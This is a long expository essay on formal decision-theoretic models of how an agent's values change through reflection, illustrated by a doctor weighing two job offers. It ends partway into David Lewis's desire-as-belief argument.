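# Formal models of how an agent's values change through reflection

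## What must a model of changing values explain?

Decision theory is the formal study of how an agent's beliefs and values together bear on its choices. An agent is anything, usually a person, that can deliberate and act. Decision theorists have worked out in detail how an agent's beliefs should change when it learns something, but they have done much less work on how its values should change. Their standard models start with a fixed set of basic preferences and derive from these what the agent should do. But people do revise what they want, sometimes through reflection, which here means thinking about one's own values and reasons rather than gathering new facts about the world. Since the 1970s, philosophers, logicians and economists have proposed ways to extend decision theory's formal tools to agents whose values change.

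### One reversal, four causes

Ana is a doctor with two job offers, one from a city hospital and one from a rural clinic. On Monday she prefers the hospital. She spends the week thinking about what she wants from her work and learns nothing new about either job. By Sunday she prefers the clinic.

She could have arrived at the same preference in other ways. She might have learned a new fact, such as that the research unit she had hoped to join at the hospital might never open. Or her preference might have changed through experience, if she had worked at the clinic for a month and grown fond of it. *Modelling Change in Individual Characteristics* (Franz Dietrich, 2012) gives the example of a taste for Mozart, which changes as one listens to him. Or the clinic's recruiter, short of candidates, might have spent the week flattering her and playing on her guilt about leaving the countryside, until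 wanting the clinic felt like her own idea. Most people would call that manipulation and think less of the resulting preference.

A record of only Ana's Monday and Sunday rankings leaves all of this out, because every version has the same Monday ranking and the same Sunday ranking. The causes can also occur together. A month at the clinic both teaches her facts about the night shifts and gives her a taste for the work, and a skilled recruiter may influence her without saying anything false.

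Some economists have held that changes like these never affect people's basic tastes. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), cite three kinds of evidence against this view. Appetites vary with blood sugar, hormones and age, and people outgrow childhood pleasures. People also practise self-restraint, which makes little sense unless they can plan for a future self with different wants. A modeller could redescribe much of this as a change of information, so the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

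### Preferences and utilities

A preference compares two options. Economists have often treated preferences as shorthand for choices. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, treat them as mental states that help cause choices. We need something like their reading to explain Ana's case, because she changes her mind during a week in which she chooses nothing.

Two conditions on preferences recur throughout the field. Completeness requires that for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose Ana preferred the hospital to the clinic, the clinic to a university post, and the university post to the hospital. Starting with the hospital, she would pay a little to swap it for the university post, a little more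 to swap that for the clinic, and a little more to get back to the hospital. She would then have the same job she started with and less money. Completeness is more doubtful, since an agent may have no view about some pairs.

If an agent's preferences over finitely many options are complete and transitive, a utility function can represent them by assigning higher numbers to preferred options. These numbers represent only the order of the preferences. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used lotteries to measure the strength of preferences. We can assign 10 to Ana working at the hospital with the research unit open, and 4 to her working there without it. If she is indifferent between working at the clinic for certain and an even chance of each hospital outcome, the clinic gets 7, halfway between.

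The method assumes that she values a lottery at its expected utility, the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that preferences fit this assumption exactly when they are complete and transitive and satisfy two further axioms, continuity and independence. Continuity requires that if B lies between A and C in her preferences, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not reverse the preference between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains both axioms and their difficulties.

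Utilities of this kind, like temperatures, have an arbitrary zero and unit, so multiplying them all by a positive number and adding a constant changes nothing they represent. Decision theorists therefore warn against comparing one person's utilities with another's, and the warning applies equally to one person at two times. Suppose that by Sunday the clinic has gone from 7 to 9 while the hospital outcomes keep their 10 and 4. This shows only that the clinic has moved from halfway up the interval between them to five-sixths of the way up. We cannot tell whether Ana came to value the clinic more or both hospital outcomes less without a further assumption about what stayed fixed.

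### Savage's framework

Unlike a lottery, Ana's decision doesn't come with probabilities, so she has to supply her own. A degree of belief expressed as a probability is called a credence. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage built a theory for such cases from three ingredients: states, which are features of the world outside the agent's control; consequences, which are what the agent cares about; and acts, which are functions that assign a consequence to each state. If Ana's credence that the research unit will open is 0.6, her problem looks like this, with utilities in the cells.

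| | Research unit opens (0.6) | Research unit does not open (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the hospital post | 10 | 4 |
| Take the clinic post | 7 | 7 |

The expected utility of an act f is

U(f) = Σ P(s) · u(f(s)),

where the sum runs over the states s, P is the agent's credence and u the utility of a consequence. For the hospital this comes to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6, and for the clinic to 7, so on Monday Ana prefers the hospital. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among acts satisfy his axioms, exactly one credence function and one utility function (up to the choice of zero and unit) will make the agent an expected-utility maximiser.

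An agent takes in new facts by conditioning, the rule that an agent who becomes certain of E should replace its credence in any proposition A with its earlier credence in A given E. Suppose Ana reads that the ministry has postponed its decision on funding. She thinks a postponement has probability 0.2 if the unit is going to open and 0.7 if it is not. Her earlier credence in a postponement was therefore 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.40, and her new credence that the unit will open is (0.6 × 0.2)/0.40 = 0.3. The expected utility of the hospital drops to 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8. She now prefers the clinic, although none of the utilities in the table has changed.

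By contrast, Ana's week of reflection leaves her credence at 0.6 and the hospital's value at 7.6, but raises the clinic's value from 7 to 9. Conditioning cannot explain this change, because an agent that learns nothing keeps the same credences. Savage's equation works with either value for the clinic, but nothing in his theory justifies the change from 7 to 9.

Savage's framework also makes it awkward to describe an agent whose values may change. In *Decision Problems*, the opening chapter of *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Richard Bradley (2017) lists three conditions that Savage imposes. The state must be enough to determine the consequence of each act. States must be causally and probabilistically independent of the act. And the desirability of a consequence must not depend on the state or the act that produces it. Bradley objects that efforts to meet one condition tend to break another.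 Suppose Ana's mother lives near the clinic, so that working there is worth more to Ana if her mother falls ill. To keep the value of the consequence independent of the state, Ana has to include the illness in the consequence, which becomes "work at the clinic, near an ailing mother". But Savage's acts include every possible assignment of consequences to states, so there must now be an act that yields this consequence in a state where her mother is well, and Ana is supposed to have preferences about that act too.

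The requirement that states be independent of acts causes even more trouble when values change. Whether Ana will come to love country practice is clearly relevant to her decision, but it is more likely if she goes to the clinic, so Savage cannot count it as a state. Ana would have to look for an underlying disposition, already in place whatever she does, that determines how each post would affect her.

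### The Jeffrey–Bolker framework

Richard Jeffrey, in a theory he published in 1965, did away with the three separate ingredients. The objects of belief and of desire are all propositions, and acts are just the propositions that the agent can make true at will. Each proposition to which the agent gives some probability has a desirability as well, which one can think of as how welcome the news of its truth would be. If p₁, p₂, … are mutually exclusive ways for p to be true and between them cover all the ways, then

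Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) · P(pᵢ | p).

The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how probable each way is given that the proposition is true.

In the clinic example, Ana thinks she has an even chance of coming to love country practice if she takes the post. Taking the post has desirability 9 if she comes to love the work and 5 if she doesn't, so the clinic's desirability is 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 5 = 7, as before. If she went to the hospital instead, her chance of coming to love country practice might be only 0.1. The formula allows for this difference because it already uses probabilities conditional on the act.

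A second difference is that Savage's table treats the clinic's 7 as basic, the utility of a final consequence, while Jeffrey's framework treats it as an average of the values of more specific possibilities, each of which could be an average in turn. Suppose that during the week Ana thought about her own character and raised her estimate of the chance that she would come to love the work from 0.5 to 0.8. The clinic is then worth 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 5 = 8.2 and ranks above the hospital. Savage's table would show only an unexplained change of utility, but Jeffrey's framework represents it as a change in Ana's beliefs about herself. She might equally have revised the 9 and the 5 instead, and Jeffrey's framework can express that too. It can also express preferences about preferences, since "Ana prefers the clinic" is itself a proposition, whose truth she may welcome or regret.

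The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the theorem that underpins the theory. It requires a domain of propositions that can be divided without end, and preferences over them that are complete, transitive and continuous. It also requires two more distinctive axioms, averaging and impartiality. Under averaging, if p and q are incompatible, "p or q" cannot rank above both or below both. Impartiality amounts to a consistency check on whether two equally desirable propositions are also equally probable. Jeffrey admitted, "The axiom is there because we need it."

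The flexibility has a price, which is that preferences no longer fix credences. The encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl* gives the formula. With zero as the desirability of a proposition that is bound to be true, one can replace P and Des by

P′(X) = P(X) · [1 + λ · Des(X)] and Des′(X) = Des(X) · (1 + λ) / (1 + λ · Des(X))

for any λ within certain bounds, and every preference stays as it was. Let Ana have credence 0.5 that country practice will suit her, with desirability 1 if it does and −1 if it does not, and let these be the best and worst things in view. Taking λ = 0.5 turns this into credence 0.75, with desirabilities 1 and −3. The average is zero both times, and the two versions of Ana rank all propositions alike. Her rankings on Monday and on Sunday therefore leave open how much of the change lay in her beliefs and how much in her desires. Economists who wanted to read beliefs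 off choices have found this unwelcome. James Joyce, a philosopher who has defended Jeffrey's theory, thinks it right, and has pointed out that one can restore uniqueness by adding conditions on the agent's comparative beliefs. For a theory of reflection, it means that one needs evidence about what went on in Ana's thinking as well as about what she came to prefer.

Jeffrey did not supply a rule for revising values either. His 1977 model of preference change keeps the utilities of complete possible worlds fixed and lets the agent accept a proposition A. As Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff present it, the new value of any proposition X is the old value of "A and X". If Ana accepts nothing that she did not already accept, A excludes no possibility and every value stays the same. So the model covers the version of her story in which she learns new facts about the hospital. It covers the week of reflection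 only if she learned something that week, perhaps about herself.

### Fundamental and derived preferences

If asked on Monday why she prefers the hospital, Ana will mention research. She prefers jobs with research to jobs without, and believes the hospital is likely to offer some. Her preference for the hospital is derived, meaning that she holds it because of another preference together with a belief, and it can change when the belief does. If asked why she prefers jobs with research, she may give a further reason, but at some point she will say that she just does. A preference that does not rest on other preferences together with beliefs is fundamental. The distinction fits naturally into Savage's framework, where the ranking of consequences is basic and the ranking of acts follows from it. Jeffrey's single desirability function does not make this distinction, and Strohmaier and Messerli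 propose to base it on the agent's psychology, specifically on which attitudes ground and justify which others.

They also respond to Bradley's suggestion that perhaps no preference is fundamental, because even a liking for chocolate over strawberry ice cream depends on beliefs. They argue that if every preference rested on another, the chain would either go on forever, which is impossible for a finite mind, or circle back on itself, which would be a poor justification. This seems right, though someone who thinks preferences can justify one another would accept the circle. Even someone who doubts that any preference is fundamental can distinguish changes that start from what Ana wants from changes that start from what she believes, and standard theory lacks an account of the former whether or not any preference is fundamental.

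New information can change fundamental preferences as well as derived ones. Strohmaier and Messerli describe an outgoing person who learns from a letter that someone close has died, and who loses all taste for company. The letter caused the change, but no deeper preference combined with the news to make solitude the sensible conclusion, so the preference it altered was fundamental. Reflection can also produce a merely derived change. Ana may have believed all along that the clinic would let her follow patients for years, and wanted exactly that, but connected the two only when she reflected.

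A model of such changes can aim to describe how preferences change, to prescribe how they should change, or, as many do, both. In a model from 1984, Michael Cohen and Robert Axelrod had an agent try a policy, observe the result and adjust its preferences when the result surprised it. The claim that surprise changes preferences is descriptive, but they also showed that the adjusting agent outperformed one with fixed preferences over a wide range of settings, which is an argument for adjusting. Descriptive and prescriptive claims need different evidence. If Ana's colleagues report that most young doctors drift towards hospitals, that is evidence against a prediction that reflection leads to clinics, but it does not show that she has reasoned badly.

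### Five requirements

A model that is to make sense of Ana's week has to answer five questions.

1. What is the input to reflection? For conditioning the input is a proposition learned. Ana has none about the posts, so the modeller must find something else: a reason she had neglected, a comparison she had never made, a possibility that had not occurred to her. Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, in *Preference Change*, note that most models of rational action assume a complete list of possible states and actions at the outset, which excludes the last of these. Expected utility theory by itself has no vocabulary for an agent's reasons either, only for the preferences that result.

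2. What rule yields the new values? Given a prior credence and a piece of evidence, conditioning delivers a single answer. "Ana now prefers the clinic to the hospital" does not. If the university post used to lie between them, she might now place it first, second or last.

3. What stays fixed? If everything may move at once, any ranking can follow any other and the model excludes nothing. When Ana conditioned on the postponement, her credences given a postponement stayed as they were and so did her utilities. Under reflection she might keep her picture of each post and change the weight she gives to research, or keep her principles and change a particular judgement. The missing zero and unit of utility make the question pressing even for someone who only wants to say how far her values have moved.

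4. What distinguishes a good change from a bad one? On the view that philosophers trace to David Hume, one can criticise a fundamental preference only for clashing with others, and the preferences that Ana gets from the recruiter may be perfectly consistent. A more demanding standard appeals to the preferences she would have after thorough deliberation, calm, fully informed and free of errors. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff object that there seems to be no easy way of working out what those would be. History appears to matter as well. They recount Elijah Millgram's story of a car salesman who makes himself like his brand's useless accessories in order to sell them. Laid off and then offered a car with all the extras, he remembers how he came by the liking and declines to act on it.

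5. How should the agent choose beforehand, knowing that its values may change? Suppose Ana on Monday sees an even chance that a week's reflection will send her to the clinic. By Monday's utilities, reflecting is worth 0.5 × 7.6 + 0.5 × 7 = 7.3, and accepting the hospital at once is worth 7.6. One participant in *'Theories of Values' and 'Theories of Agents'*, an online dialogue about the limits of expected utility theory, puts the general point: most changes to an agent's preferences make those preferences less likely to be satisfied, so a rational agent should want to keep them as they are. The other participant answers that the theory offers only a static picture of agents. Yet taking a week to think before accepting a job looks like good sense, and whoever wants to vindicate it must find a value in the week that Monday's utilities leave out.

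## Is reflection a way of learning what one already values?

People often describe a change like Ana's as a discovery. On Sunday she might tell a friend that she had wanted the clinic all along and had only now realised it. If that is literally true, decision theory needs only a small extension. Ana has had the same utility function all week, but on Monday she didn't know which one it was. She can treat it the way she treats the research unit's funding, as an unknown fact that she can assign credences to and get evidence about. An agent in this position has value uncertainty, which means that it spreads its credence over several hypotheses about what it values.

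### Adaptive utility

In the 1970s, the economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a theory along these lines, called adaptive utility. In standard theory, an agent can be surprised by the result of a choice, but not by how much it likes the result. Cyert and DeGroot's agent compares the utility it expected from an experience with the utility it got, and uses any difference as evidence about its own utility function.

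Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, supplied foundations that Cyert and DeGroot had left out. He writes θ for what he calls the agent's state of mind. Each possible value of θ comes with a complete, ordinary utility function u(· | θ), and the adaptive utility of an option d is the average of these functions, weighted by the agent's credences:

A(d) = Σ P(θ) · u(d | θ).

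He argues that an agent who accepts the usual axioms for uncertain utilities as well as ordinary prizes should choose the option with the highest A(d). The true θ is fixed and the agent cannot choose it, so learning changes only the agent's credences.

For a single choice this amounts to ordinary decision theory with an averaged utility function. The two differ when one choice follows another. Houlding imagines a shopper who knows that she gets utility 1 from an apple but has never eaten a banana. She has credence 0.4 that bananas are worth 1.5 to her and 0.6 that they are worth 0.5, which averages to 0.9, so for a single lunch she should buy the apple. But suppose she is choosing for three lunches, and tasting a banana has a 70 per cent chance of pointing her to its true value. Starting with the banana then gives her an expected total of about 3.02, against 3 for an apple every day. Cyert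 and DeGroot (1987), in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, describe such exploration as an investment that yields information.

There is some evidence that people behave this way. Houlding reports a study by Tülin Erdem and Michael Keane of three years of detergent purchases by 3,000 American households. A model in which shoppers try unfamiliar brands partly to learn about them fitted the data slightly better than one in which they always buy what currently looks best. However, the study doesn't show that shoppers were learning about their own tastes, because they may have been learning only how well each detergent removes stains.

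### Ana's week as evidence

Suppose Ana has two hypotheses about herself. Under H1, income matters most to her, and under H2, service does. On Monday, her credences are 0.7 in H1 and 0.3 in H2, and the utilities are as follows.

| | H1: income matters most (0.7) | H2: service matters most (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| City hospital | 10 | 4 |
| Rural clinic | 4 | 12 |

The table is laid out like one of Savage's, but its columns are hypotheses about Ana rather than states of the hospital. On Monday, the adaptive utility of the hospital is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2 and that of the clinic is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 12 = 6.4, so she prefers the hospital.

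On Wednesday she imagines telling her old teacher that she has taken the hospital post, and feels ashamed. She thinks she would have this reaction with probability 0.2 if H1 were true and 0.8 if H2 were. Her Monday credence that the exercise would make her ashamed was therefore 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38, and conditioning on the shame gives

P(H2 | shame) = (0.3 × 0.8) / 0.38 ≈ 0.63.

The hospital is now worth about 0.37 × 10 + 0.63 × 4 ≈ 6.2 and the clinic about 0.37 × 4 + 0.63 × 12 ≈ 9.1. Her ranking has reversed, although no number in the table has changed and she has learned nothing about either post. She prefers the clinic whenever her credence in H2 is above 3/7, or about 0.43.

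The exercise might also have left her untroubled, which had probability 0.62. Her credence in H2 would then have fallen to 0.06/0.62 ≈ 0.10, with the hospital at about 9.4 and the clinic at 4.8. On Monday she can't tell which way the exercise will go, but she can work out the average of the two possible results:

0.38 × 0.63 + 0.62 × 0.10 ≈ 0.30.

Her expected later credence in H2 equals her present credence. Each post's two possible later values also average to its present value, which is 8.2 for the hospital and 6.4 for the clinic.

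### Why it can pay to think first

The statistician I. J. Good, in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), gave a general argument for collecting evidence before acting. If evidence costs nothing, an agent never lowers its expected utility by looking at it before choosing, and raises it if some possible result would make a different option strictly better. The expected gain is

Σ P(e) · max A(d | e) − max A(d),

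where e ranges over the possible results and each maximum is over the options d. The proof is short. Let d be the option that is best now. The agent could look at the evidence, ignore it and choose d anyway. Since the later values of d average to its present value, this policy has the same expected utility as choosing d at once. Choosing the best option after each result must do at least as well.

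If Ana accepts the hospital on Monday, she expects 8.2. If she does the exercise first, she will choose the clinic if she feels ashamed and the hospital otherwise, and expects 0.38 × 9.05 + 0.62 × 9.42 = 9.28. Reflecting first is therefore worth about 1.1 units to her, and she should take the week unless its drawbacks outweigh that gain. If the exercise revealed her values with perfect reliability, she would expect 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 12 = 10.6, a gain of 2.4.

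This answers the objection that a week's thought threatens to frustrate the preferences Ana has now. The earlier calculation, in which reflection left her 0.3 units worse off, treated her possible change of mind as unrelated to what was worth choosing. Under the same assumption here, Ana would switch to the clinic with probability 0.38 whichever hypothesis was true, and she would expect 0.38 × 6.4 + 0.62 × 8.2 ≈ 7.5, a loss of about 0.7. Reflection helps her because she is four times as likely to feel ashamed, and so to switch, if the clinic does suit her values better.

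The theorem applies only if the offers are still open on Sunday, Ana expects to respond to the evidence by conditioning, and the thinking reveals her utility function without altering it. Even then, the gain can be zero. If Ana had started with credence 0.9 in H1, feeling ashamed would have raised her credence in H2 only to about 0.31, so she would have taken the hospital post in any case.

Uncertainty about values can also affect how useful it is to learn ordinary facts. In one of Houlding's examples, an agent must choose between two acts without knowing which leads to which of two rewards. If the agent knows that it gets a utility of 1 from one reward and 0 from the other, finding out which act leads where raises its expected utility from 0.5 to 1. If it thinks itself equally likely to prefer either reward, the same discovery is worth nothing. In a second example, the facts become less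 valuable as the agent grows more certain of its preferences, because it is increasingly sure that it likes both rewards equally, so working out what one wants before gathering facts is not always best.

### Predictable changes of mind

The averaging that Good's proof relies on is closely related to a principle that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in *Belief and the Will* (1984). His reflection principle concerns an agent's attitude to its own future credences, and has nothing specially to do with reflection in the sense of thinking about one's values. It requires that

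P_now(H | P_later(H) = r) = r.

Supposing that her credence in H2 will be 0.63 on Wednesday, Ana should already have credence 0.63 in it. Her present credence should therefore equal the average of the credences she may have later. Van Fraassen supported the principle by arguing that an agent who violates it will accept a series of bets that are each fair by the agent's credences at the time but together guarantee a loss.

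This is too strong as a rule for every change of belief. David Christensen objected in 1991 with an imaginary drug that makes people confident they can fly. Someone about to take it expects to have that confidence soon, but clearly shouldn't adopt it now. Similarly, suppose Ana knows on Monday that a week of flattery from the clinic's recruiter would raise her credence in H2 to 0.6 whether or not H2 was true. Under the principle, she should adopt 0.6 straight away and take the clinic post without meeting him. She would do better to keep her credence at 0.3 and avoid him. The reflection principle holds for changes that the agent regards as learning, and an agent who expects to violate it has reason to distrust the change she expects.

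This gives Ana a partial test. If she can predict on Monday that a week's thought will leave her keener on the clinic, then either her Monday credences are out of date or the week isn't a source of evidence. If she knows that most doctors in her position come to favour service once they think about it, and she trusts their thinking, she should raise her credence in H2 now.

A check on the average alone will not reveal every bad influence. Suppose both employers send a flatterer, and a coin toss decides which one meets her. The clinic's flatterer would raise her credence in H2 to 0.6, and the hospital's would lower it to 0. Her expected later credence is 0.3, the same as her current credence, but she would learn nothing about herself from either flatterer. The case does violate van Fraassen's full principle, which requires her credence in H2 to be 0.6 on the supposition that her later credence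 will be 0.6. On that supposition it should still be 0.3, because she would have learned only how the coin fell.

### The list, the scale and the likelihood

To run this calculation, Ana needs a complete list of hypotheses, because conditioning never raises a credence from zero. If independence matters most to her but she gave that possibility no credence on Monday, she won't discover this however much shame or longing she feels. She could give a little credence to "something else", but she can't fill in the utilities in that column of the table without knowing what the something is.

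She also needs a common scale for the two utility functions. If Ana doubles the numbers under H2, giving the hospital 8 and the clinic 24, they still represent the same preferences. But on Monday the hospital would be worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4 and the clinic 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 24 = 10, so she would prefer the clinic before doing any thinking. The calculation depends on how much is at stake for her under one hypothesis compared with the other, and neither utility function contains that information.

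Craig Boutilier, a computer scientist, solved this problem for cases in which the best and worst outcomes are the same under every hypothesis, by giving each of the two a fixed utility across all the hypotheses. As Houlding points out, this excludes many cases of interest. It excludes Ana's if she has only two posts to compare, since the best post under H1 is the worst under H2. Houlding instead has the agent rank pairs of an outcome and a state of mind. Ana's numbers imply that she is indifferent between a sure outcome and a gamble. The sure outcome is working at the hospital as someone who cares most about income. The gamble gives her a 75 per cent chance of working at the clinic as someone who cares most about service, and a 25 per cent chance of a mismatched post. She can never play such a gamble. Houlding concedes this, and also that an agent able to rank all the pairs directly would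 have lost much of its reason for using the theory, which was that it didn't know its preferences.

The same difficulty comes up when people are unsure which moral theory is true. Riedener (2021), in *Uncertain Values*, defends the view that they should maximise expected value across the theories they find credible, and he thinks one of the main things this view has to explain is how to compare value differences between theories. Several philosophers, among them Edward Gracely and James Hudson, think such comparisons are meaningless. Riedener adds that the probabilities need explaining too. If someone gives a moral theory a probability of 0.05, rather than just calling it implausible, we can't understand them until they tell us what the number means. Ana's 0.7 for H1 is slightly easier to interpret, because H1 is about her own psychology and has some bearing on what she will feel and do,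 though a bet on H1 would still be hard to settle.

The likelihoods are the hardest part to justify. Only their ratio matters for Ana's posterior credences, and hers was 4 to 1. She prefers the clinic after the exercise if the ratio is above 1.75. Suppose she remembers that in the village where she grew up everyone felt ashamed of leaving, including people who cared a great deal about money. She might then raise the probability of shame under H1 from 0.2 to 0.6. The ratio drops to 1.33, her credence in H2 rises only to 0.36, and she stays with the hospital. Her choice therefore depends on whether the shame is a sign of what she values or a leftover from her upbringing.

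The shopper eats the banana and notices how much she enjoys it, which plausibly explains why the experience is evidence about her utility function. Ana has tried neither post. Houlding discusses an example from Cyert and DeGroot that is closer to her situation, in which a woman selling her house receives an offer at her asking price and finds that she no longer wants to sell at it. He doubts that adaptive utility explains such cases, because it could do so only if merely being offered a choice taught people something about their preferences. Perhaps it can, since a real offer may make the seller imagine moving out more vividly than before, and she couldn't have observed her reaction earlier. But the theory would then have to explain why vivid imagining is a guide to someone's utility function. That can't be checked independently, because we have access to Ana's utility function only through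 her feelings, choices and judgements.

One can describe part of what she does that week as working out consequences of what she already believed. This fits the model badly for a separate reason: an ideal Bayesian agent is logically omniscient, so it already knows all the consequences of its beliefs.

### Stigler and Becker's stable tastes

Economists can hold that basic tastes never change without supposing that anyone is uncertain about them. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) propose that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar among people, and explain differences in behaviour by differences in prices and incomes. They admit that this rule for research can't be proved directly, and say it should be judged by how much it explains. They object that, under the usual approach, an economist who attributes a change in behaviour to a change in taste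 has stopped explaining it.

Stigler and Becker's main device is to redefine what people have tastes for. On this view, people want what Stigler and Becker call music appreciation, and they want concert tickets only because tickets, combined with time and skill, produce it. In their notation a person maximises U(M, Z), where M is music appreciation and Z is everything else, and M depends on the time spent on music and on the skill built up by past listening. Suppose an hour of listening gives a beginner one unit of appreciation and an experienced listener three. A unit then takes the beginner an hour and the experienced listener 20 minutes. The experienced listener consumes more appreciation because each unit now takes her less time. An observer would say that she had acquired a taste for music, but the function U has not changed.

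Heroin works in reverse, because each use reduces the user's capacity to produce the euphoria they want later. If one dose gives 10 units of euphoria at first and only 4 after a year, each unit costs more, and the user might choose only 8 units but need two doses to get them. Heroin use rises in this way only if the user's demand for euphoria doesn't drop much as its price rises. Stigler and Becker conclude that this unresponsive demand causes heroin addiction, whereas most people would call it an effect of the addiction.

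Fashion seems to be a harder case for Stigler and Becker, because people abandon clothes that they liked a year ago and that are still in good condition. They answer that fashionable people want social distinction, and want it as much as ever. A coat confers distinction only while few others have one like it, so people whose desire for distinction never changes still keep replacing their clothes. Cyert and DeGroot had suggested instead that consumers drop products as they learn more about their own preferences. Houlding thinks it more likely that the preferences themselves change with fads. All three accounts can explain why people stop buying a certain coat, so choosing between them would require evidence about people's reasons for stopping.

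Stigler and Becker's approach suits the version of Ana's story in which she works at the clinic for a month. As she gets better at country medicine, each day of it brings her more satisfaction, while her underlying tastes stay the same. The approach explains the week of reflection much less well. Neither post became cheaper to take or better paid, and Ana got no better at either job. Her hours of thought could count as an investment in her ability to appreciate rural practice, but the only evidence of that investment would be her change of preference.

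A defender of stable tastes can attribute every change of preference to something the agent has learned, as the adaptive utility model does. Richard Bradley's *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2009) compares this strategy with models that let more of the agent's attitudes vary. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, object that this strategy keeps tastes fixed only by giving the agent an implausibly large set of beliefs and preferences. The agent must already have given some probability to every possibility that could ever matter to its preferences. If ten considerations might each matter to Ana either a lot or a little, there are 1,024 hypotheses about what she values. She needs a credence in each hypothesis, a utility for each post under each hypothesis, and a probability for every feeling she might have during the week. She is unlikely to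 have had all of this in mind on Monday.

Dietrich and List also argue that information cannot explain every change of preference. If it did, a rational agent's plans would always be consistent over time, but a man fighting an alcohol addiction may refuse to enter a bar because he expects that once inside he will want to drink. They also think changes due to information would mostly be irreversible, because learning rules out possibilities and never restores them, whereas people switch back and forth between preferences as their surroundings change.

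The point about irreversibility is weaker than it looks, because a ranking can reverse more than once even though conditioning permanently rules out whatever conflicts with the evidence. If Ana has a feeling on Friday that favours H1 by 4 to 1, her credence in H2 returns to 0.3 and she prefers the hospital again. But each reversal needs new evidence, and the man outside the bar expects none, because he knows exactly how the wine will smell. He cannot regard a change of preference that he foresees so clearly, and would regret, as learning what he values.

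Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, give further cases, including a businessman who survives a plane crash and devotes his life to charity, and a poor person who becomes rich and stops caring about features of policies that affect the poor. The second case is harder to explain as learning what one already values. The crash may have taught the businessman something, if only how easily he might die, but the newly rich person still knows everything about poverty that he knew before. His indifference could be a discovery about his values only if he had been mistaken about them for all the years he cared.

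### Learning values from other people

A child who comes to share her family's morality also seems to learn values, and psychologists have built a fairly detailed Bayesian model of how this happens. In *Learning a Commonsense Moral Theory* (2017), Max Kleiman-Weiner, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum ask how children get from a few observed judgements to a moral outlook that they can apply to new people and situations. In their model, a person's moral theory consists of weights that determine how much the welfare of different people counts in that person's own utility. A learner watches others make choices in which they must put some people's interests above others', and infers their weights from those choices.

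The inference is hierarchical, meaning the learner has credences about both particular weights and the general principles that produce them. Suppose a girl sees her aunt help a nephew at a stranger's expense. She could conclude that her aunt cares about this nephew. She could also conclude that her aunt cares about relatives in general, which would let her predict how her aunt would treat a cousin the girl has never seen. Because each observation is evidence about the principles as well as the individuals, a few noisy observations can support many predictions.

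So far the learner has found out only what other people value. To explain how she comes to have values of her own, Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum add meta-values, which are preferences about which moral theory to hold. One is a preference for agreement with the inferred values of other people, and the other is for agreement between the learner's moral principles and her attachments to particular people. As a simplified example, suppose the people Ana respects give the welfare of rural strangers a weight of 0.4 relative to their own, while her affection for a former patient from the countryside would fit a weight of 0.8. If she minimises the sum of the squared distances from 0.4 and 0.8, she settles on 0.6. If she later grows closer to the patient, the weight she gives all rural strangers will rise further, to their benefit.

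In the simulations, learners recovered moral theories from sparse and noisy observations and generalised them to new people and new dilemmas. The three psychologists also used the model to study how values change as each generation learns from the last. Depending on the conditions, values changed greatly within a few generations or moved slowly. Because the learners were simulated, these results show that the proposed mechanism can produce both patterns, but not that it produced any particular moral change in history.

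The model uses Bayes' rule only for learning other people's values. A learner's beliefs about her aunt's values can be right or wrong because the aunt already has those values. When the learner settles her own weights, she fits them to the people around her and to her attachments, and she isn't estimating a hidden quantity. Two children raised in different families would settle on different weights, and in the model neither would be mistaken about a utility function she had from the start.

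## Can values be treated as beliefs about what is good?

Many people think that, unlike the child in the psychologists' model, someone who settles her own values can get them wrong. When Ana comes to prefer the clinic, she may believe she has discovered that working there would be good, whatever she used to want. If wanting something were the same as believing it to be good, decision theorists wouldn't need a separate theory of value change. Conditioning would revise Ana's beliefs about what is good just as it revises her beliefs about the research unit, and her desires would change to match.

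In *Desire as belief* (1988, reprinted 1999), the philosopher David Lewis argued that identifying values with beliefs about what is good conflicts with Jeffrey's decision theory, in which an agent gives propositions both credences and desirabilities. Lewis was defending the view, which he took from Hume, that only desires move people to act. He imagines an opponent who describes a department choosing between two job candidates. You would much rather work with Neiss, an old friend, than with the disagreeable Meane, but Meane is slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe that hiring him would be good, and the opponent concludes that a belief has moved you against your desires. Lewis replies that you also had a desire to hire the best candidate, though you felt no enthusiasm for it.

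His theorem concerns a more precise claim, that a rational agent desires each thing exactly as strongly as it believes that thing to be good. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016) point out in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* that "good" could mean "would satisfy Ana's considered desires" just as well as "objectively good", so the theorem also matters to people who think values are subjective.

### How conditioning breaks the match

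Lewis writes A°, pronounced "A halo", for the proposition that A is good. He ignores degrees of goodness and puts desirabilities on a scale from 0 to 1. The desire-as-belief thesis is then

Des(A) = P(A°)

for every proposition A and every rational agent, both before and after the agent learns something.

Suppose that the ministry will decide where Ana works, so that we don't have to ask what credences she should have about her own choices. Let A be the proposition that the ministry sends her to the clinic. The simpler of Lewis's two proofs, from *Desire as belief II* (1996, reprinted 1999), goes as follows.

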